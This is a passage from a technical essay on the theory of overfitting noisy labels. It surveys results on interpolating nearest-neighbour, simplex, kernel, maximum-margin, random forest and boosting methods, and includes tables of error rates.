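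A perfect bound on squared error would not explain the classification results either. When q is between 0.5 and 0.75, the interpolant of the labels outputs values close to zero on new cases, so its squared error against labels of ±1 is close to 1. Any valid bound on that error must be at least as large, even though the classifier is almost always right.

### What classification success says about regression

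Good regression implies good classification. Bühlmann and Yu use the standard result that a classifier's excess error is at most the average absolute error in its estimate of the expected label. If the mean squared error of that estimate is 0.01, the excess classification error is at most 10 percentage points. The table of survival and contamination shows that good classification does not imply good regression.

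The low error of AdaBoost and random forests in Wyner and colleagues' simulations is therefore evidence that the two methods' votes usually have the right sign. It does not show that the size of a vote accurately estimates the probability of a label, or that a similar method would predict noisy numbers well. The kernel experiments are better evidence about regression because they measured squared error directly. Muthukumar and colleagues' theorems do not cover those experiments, since the proofs do not extend to kernels.

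Classification has less of an advantage over regression when labels are noisy. Bühlmann and Yu explain that errors in the estimated function matter mainly near the threshold, where a small error can change the predicted class. If the expected label at some point is 0.8, flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces it to 0.48. An estimate that is 0.5 too low then has the wrong sign, although it would have had the right sign before the flips.

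## What can be proved about methods that fit noisy labels?

Most of the bounds so far limit how far a classifier's true error can exceed its training error. Another approach is to calculate directly what the method will predict for a new case. This requires stronger assumptions about the data and a method simple enough to analyse, but it needs no complexity term.

### Copying the nearest label

The one-nearest-neighbour rule is the oldest example. As noted earlier, its error with unlimited data is at most twice the Bayes error. A slightly sharper form of this limit is

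error of one-nearest-neighbour ≤ 2R(1 − R),

where R is the Bayes error. If R is 5%, the rule errs on at most 9.5% of new cases, although it reproduces every wrong label. In regression it copies one noisy value, so its excess squared error tends to σ², the variance of the noise.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by what happens to the error on a fixed problem as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to the Bayes error, and tempered if it settles above the Bayes error but below that of random guessing. It is catastrophic if the classifier ends up no better than guessing or, in regression, if the squared error grows without limit. One-nearest-neighbour is tempered, and so were the neural networks they trained to fit every label of noisy image data. More training images did not remove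 the extra error, but stopping training early brought networks close to benign behaviour.

### Averaging over a simplex

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analysed a rule that fits the data exactly and does better than one-nearest-neighbour in high dimensions. It divides the space between the training points into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and shapes with d + 1 corners in d dimensions. At each point inside a simplex, the rule computes a weighted average of the labels at the corners. Each corner's weight falls linearly from 1 at that corner to 0 on the opposite face.

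Suppose one corner of the simplex has a wrong label and the others are right. The prediction is wrong only where the noisy corner has more than half the weight. That region is a half-size copy of the simplex, so it fills 1/2^d of the volume. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on about 1/d of the volume. In ten dimensions, these shares are about 0.1% and 10%.

This case makes the method look better than it is, because a simplex with many corners usually has more than one wrong label. With 20% noise and ten dimensions, an average of 2.2 of the 11 corners have wrong labels. The table accounts for this, assuming that the simplices are small enough to lie within one class and that noise affects each corner independently.

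| Dimensions | Disagreement with the Bayes classifier, 20% noise | Excess squared error in regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0.67σ² |
| 2 | 17.6% | 0.50σ² |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.17σ² |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.09σ² |

One-nearest-neighbour would give 20% and σ² in every row. The last column follows from a formula that Belkin and colleagues proved. The noise remaining at a point is σ² times the sum of the squared corner weights, and this sum averages 2/(d + 2) over a simplex.

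Overfitting is therefore tempered in any fixed dimension d, but it becomes nearly harmless as d grows. For classification, Belkin and colleagues proved that the limiting error is at most R(1 + c₁·exp(−c₂d)), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This bound assumes unlimited data. The data needed to approach the limit grow quickly with the dimension, because halving the distance between neighbouring points takes about 2^d times as many points.

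### A "margin condition" that is not about votes

The exponential bound assumes what Belkin and colleagues call a hard margin condition, which requires the probability of label +1 to differ from one half by at least some fixed h > 0 for every case. A softer version allows the probability to be closer to one half for some cases, as long as the share of cases within t of one half is at most B·t^β for constants B and β.

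This condition restricts the source of the data, in particular how noisy the labels may be near the boundary between the classes. It involves no classifier, so despite its name it is unrelated to the margin of a vote. If the true label is certain for every case and noise then flips 20% of labels at random, the hard condition holds with h = 0.3. The same noise drives the training margins of votes over simple classifiers towards zero.

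### Weights that are infinite at the data

The other rule that Belkin and colleagues studied is consistent in every dimension. Its prediction at x is a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest training examples. An example at distance r from x gets the weight (r/r₀)^(−δ), where r₀ is the distance from x to the (k+1)th nearest example. As x approaches a training example, that example's weight goes to infinity, so the average converges to its label and the rule interpolates exactly.

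The infinite weights add little error because few new cases fall near any single training point. In d dimensions, the chance that a new case falls within distance r of a given training point shrinks like r^d. If δ is below d/2, the average squared weight is finite, and the noise left after averaging is still of order σ²/k. With ten dimensions and δ = 2, for example, this noise is about 7% greater than with equal weights, which would not fit the labels.

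The remaining error comes from the true values at the neighbours differing from the true value at x, and it grows with k. The best k balances this error against the error from noise. If the true function changes at a bounded rate, k should be proportional to n^(2/(2+d)), where n is the number of training examples. The excess squared error then shrinks like n^(−2/(2+d)). No method has a faster rate over all such functions, so exact interpolation increases the error by at most a constant factor. The rate is still slow in high dimensions. With ten features, dividing the error by 10 takes a million times as much data.

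The choice of weights matters a great deal. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, studied an older rule in which all n training examples vote, each with weight 1/r^β, where r is its distance from the point being classified. In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest example is roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its weight is roughly proportional to i^(−β/d).

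| Exponent | Which examples decide the vote | Overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β > d | the few nearest | tempered |
| β = d | all scales contribute about equally | benign |
| β < d | mostly distant ones | catastrophic |

When β = d, the correct votes near x outweigh the wrong ones by an amount that grows like ln n, while random variation in the noise contributes only a bounded amount. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved this case in 1998. When β is below d, the rule can fail even with hardly any noise, because distant examples from the other class outvote the near ones. Barzilai and colleagues call an error "catastrophic" if it stays above a constant however low the noise rate is. The rule with k neighbours works with a range of exponents because it leaves out the distant examples.

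Belkin and colleagues proved that if every label has some chance of being wrong, even a consistent rule that fits the noisy labels will, with enough data, misclassify points arbitrarily close to every case. The total probability of these points tends to zero, so random testing rarely finds them, but a deliberate search can. They suggest that this may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people see no difference, although a neural network's answer changes.

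### Kernel machines in a fixed dimension

Kernel machines that fit noisy labels did well in the experiments of Belkin, Ma and Mandal. But in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved that minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplacian kernel is not consistent in a fixed dimension, for any kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data. They treat wide and narrow kernels separately in the proof.

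1. *Wide kernels.* At each training point, the fitted function misses the true function by the full amount of the noise. The kernel makes it too smooth to return to the true function quickly. It therefore stays wrong over a region that covers a fixed share of the space around the point, however densely the points lie.
2. *Narrow kernels.* The function can return quickly, but it returns towards zero rather than the true function. It then misses much of the signal between the training points.

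The two cases cover every width. The theorem assumes an odd number of dimensions, which Rakhlin and Zhai describe as a technical convenience. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) extends the negative result to a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian. It treats the training inputs as fixed rather than random.

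Mallinar and colleagues estimated how much harm the noise does. A kernel's eigenvalues measure how easily it fits each pattern, and they are larger for smooth patterns than for wiggly ones. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−α), with α above 1, the squared error tends to ασ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and can't be avoided. For the Laplacian kernel in d dimensions, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is about σ²/d and overfitting is tempered. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, which makes its overfitting catastrophic.

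These figures rest on a formula from statistical physics that nobody had proved rigorously, although it matched simulations well. In one dimension, the formula gives an excess error of σ² for the Laplacian kernel. But the kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, a fit with an excess error of 0.67σ². So in this case the formula gives the right type of overfitting but not the exact amount.

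The negative results are consistent with the experiments on real data. The handwritten digits have 784 features, so an excess error that shrinks like 1/d can be too small to notice, and 15,000 examples may be too few for the error to come close to its limit under unlimited data. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the Gaussian kernel's error began to grow at a larger sample size when the dimension was higher.

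A method can fit noisy labels exactly and still be consistent. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves this for minimum-norm interpolation in any fixed dimension, using a common kernel with a very narrow spike added. The smooth part of the kernel behaves as if the method had penalised large norms and left some error on the training data. The spikes remove that error at each training point and hardly affect predictions elsewhere. The result establishes consistency for a kernel version of the spiked-smooth fits that Wyner and colleagues described for boosted trees.

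### Maximum margins in the 2-norm

Linear classifiers with the largest possible minimum margin are closer to boosting, because boosting with very small steps converges to such a classifier. They are best understood when the weights are measured by their 2-norm, as in a support vector machine.

Chatterji and Long assume that the cases of one class lie around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with independent random variation along each of d directions. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, up to a share η. With high probability,

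error on new cases ≤ η + exp(−c·‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is a positive constant. The theorem requires a small noise rate and a number of features d of at least order n² log n. It also requires d to be at least of order n‖μ‖², and ‖μ‖² to be at least of order log n.

The excess error therefore goes to zero only if ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than d, but d must also grow at least as fast as n‖μ‖². Both conditions hold if, for example, there are n^2.5 features and n^1.4 of them carry a weak signal of fixed strength. The bound on the excess error is then exp(−c′·n^0.3) for another constant c′. With 100 examples, that would mean 100,000 features, about 630 of them informative.

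The exponential loss can let mislabelled examples dominate training. Chatterji and Long proved, as a key step, that under their assumptions no training example's loss exceeds another's by more than a constant factor, so the classifier can fit the wrong labels without sacrificing the informative features.

In a simulation with 100 examples and 5% noise, adding irrelevant features lowered the test error at first, then raised it. With too many irrelevant features, no method can find the signal.

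### Maximum margins in the 1-norm

Boosting's own margin uses the 1-norm, and the results are much weaker. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, studied independent, normally distributed features, of which only a few determine the true label. Noise corrupts a constant share of the training labels. If d is much larger than n, the maximum-margin classifier disagrees with the true label on a share of new cases close to

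√(κ / ln(d/n)),

where κ depends only on the noise. The result includes a matching lower bound, so a sharper proof could not give a faster rate.

Stojanovic and colleagues call the overfitting benign because the error tends to zero as d/n grows. Their number of features grows faster than the number of examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues consider fixed problems. The error falls very slowly. Halving it requires raising d/n to the fourth power, for instance from 100 features per example to 100 million. If d = n², going from 100 examples to 10,000 reduces the error only by a factor of about 1.4. Stojanovic and colleagues say that their theorem can be read as a negative result, since methods that limit the weights and don't fit every label have far lower error.

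Their bounds hold for every classifier that fits the labels with a margin close to the maximum, so a booster gains nothing by stopping just short of the maximum. They also show that maximising the margin can be the wrong goal on clean data. When the labels are clean and the true weights stay fixed, the true classifier has a minimum margin of order 1/√n, while the maximum-margin classifier has one of at least order 1/n^(1/3). The maximum-margin classifier gets its larger margin by fitting chance patterns in the examples near the class boundary.

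*When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) explains the slow rate for regression. It analyses L2 boosting with infinitesimal steps, which repeatedly increases the weight of the feature most correlated with the residuals. If boosting runs until it fits the training data exactly, it reaches the solution with the smallest 1-norm. This solution uses at most n features, however many are available, so the fitted noise is concentrated in them, whereas the smallest 2-norm solution spreads it over all d features. For targets that contain only noise, the table compares the two solutions' excess squared errors as multiples of σ², omitting constants.

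| Features per example | 2-norm, n/d | 1-norm, 1/ln(d/n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |

Su and colleagues proved a similar logarithmic rate when a few features vary much more than the rest. They also derived a stopping time from the noise level. Stopping at that time avoids fitting the noise and gives the best possible rate for the error at the training inputs, provided the total weight stays bounded until then.

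Liang and Sur studied a different case, in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. They derived exact formulas for the limiting margin and error, again with normally distributed features. Their results cover AdaBoost itself, if its steps are suitably scaled and it chooses among features fixed in advance. Simulations with only 400 examples matched the formulas closely.

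In this model, the exact formula for the error includes the maximum margin, and Liang and Sur conclude that the margin drives boosting's performance. But the formula also includes the ratio d/n, the strength of the signal and how the signal is distributed over the features, so two problems with equal margins can have different errors. The 1998 type of bound is useless here, because it exceeds one half even without its logarithmic factors.

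### Forests that interpolate exactly

Unlike these linear models, boosting with deep trees builds its features during training. The closest theorems about trees concern regression forests. In *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022) asked whether a forest can be consistent if each tree fits the training data exactly. They left out bootstrap sampling, so that every tree uses all n examples, and assumed the features are uniformly distributed over a cube.

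The answer depends on how the trees choose their splits. A centred forest picks a feature at random and cuts each cell through the middle, without using the data. If a tree has as many leaves as there are examples, about 37% of the leaves are empty, and the tree predicts zero in them. The chance that a new point lands in an empty leaf does not shrink as the data grow, so the forest is inconsistent even without noise. Fitting every example would take even deeper trees, with more empty leaves.

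A median forest also picks a feature at random but cuts at the median of the examples in the cell, so no leaf is empty and each leaf of a fully grown tree holds one example. Arnould and colleagues proved that an infinite forest of such trees is consistent, even though it fits the training labels exactly. Different trees place a new case with different training examples, so averaging over trees cancels the noise that each tree fits.

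The rate is slow here too. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the remaining noise is σ²/(log₂ n)^((d−1)/2). With five features, going from a thousand examples to a million divides the bound by four. With one feature the bound does not shrink, which fits Wyner and colleagues' observation that a wrong region can shrink only if there is a second direction. Trees that stop splitting somewhat earlier have an error bound that falls like a power of n, which is eventually much faster. Interpolation therefore slows convergence here, though it does not prevent consistency.

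Breiman's forests are harder to analyse because their trees use the labels to choose splits. Arnould and colleagues proved only that, in these forests, the region where the prediction depends on a single training example can shrink at least as fast as 1/n^(d−1). Shrinking is necessary for consistency, since noise cannot average out where the prediction depends on one example, but it is not sufficient. In their simulations with 2,000 fully grown trees and no bootstrap, the excess error fell towards zero as the training set grew.

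### AdaBoost with deep trees

None of these theorems shows how well AdaBoost with deep trees predicts after fitting noisy labels, and no other theorem seems to. The 1-norm results assume that the features are fixed before training, but AdaBoost with trees builds each new tree from the labels and the current example weights. Su and colleagues write that theorists often fix the base classifiers because creating features and fitting labels jointly is mathematically complex. The median forest builds its own trees, but it chooses splits without using the labels and gives every tree an equal vote.

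Proving that a method converges to a maximum margin would not explain its error on new cases either. When each tree fits the whole training set, a single noisy tree and an average of thousands both have the largest possible minimum margin, but their errors on new cases can differ greatly.

Some recent guarantees for boosting with noisy labels apply to modified algorithms. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) gives guarantees for RMBoost, a booster designed to tolerate wrong labels. In its experiments, 10% label noise raised AdaBoost's error by an average of 3.9 percentage points and 20% noise raised it by 8.8 points, while RMBoost's error rose only mildly.

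A more general result by Nikolaou applies to any classifier, including boosted deep trees. It separates the noise that a trained classifier stores from the noise that affects its predictions. All methods that fit every label store the same amount of label noise, about 2,400 bits in Nikolaou's artificial problem with 4,096 examples. The expressed information measures the effect on predictions. It is the entropy of the predictions a method would make for the same new case if it were trained separately on many fresh samples. This entropy is zero if the predictions always agree and one bit if they split evenly between two classes.

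Nikolaou proved upper and lower bounds on the excess error in terms of the expressed information and a term for cases where the most common answer is wrong. Overfitting is benign if both quantities tend to zero. The theorem does not predict whether this will happen for a particular method, but one can measure whether it does.

| Method | Expressed information | Excess error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-up table with smoothing | 0.007 bits | 0.1 points |
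| Random forest | 0.045 bits | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 bits | 6.4 points |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 0.642 bits | 12.5 points |

The look-up table returns the stored label for any case it has seen. For any other case, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the value of the one informative feature. It fits the wrong labels as completely as the other methods, but they almost never affect its prediction on a new case. A consistency proof for AdaBoost with deep trees would have to show that, as the training set grows, its predictions also stop depending on which labels are wrong.
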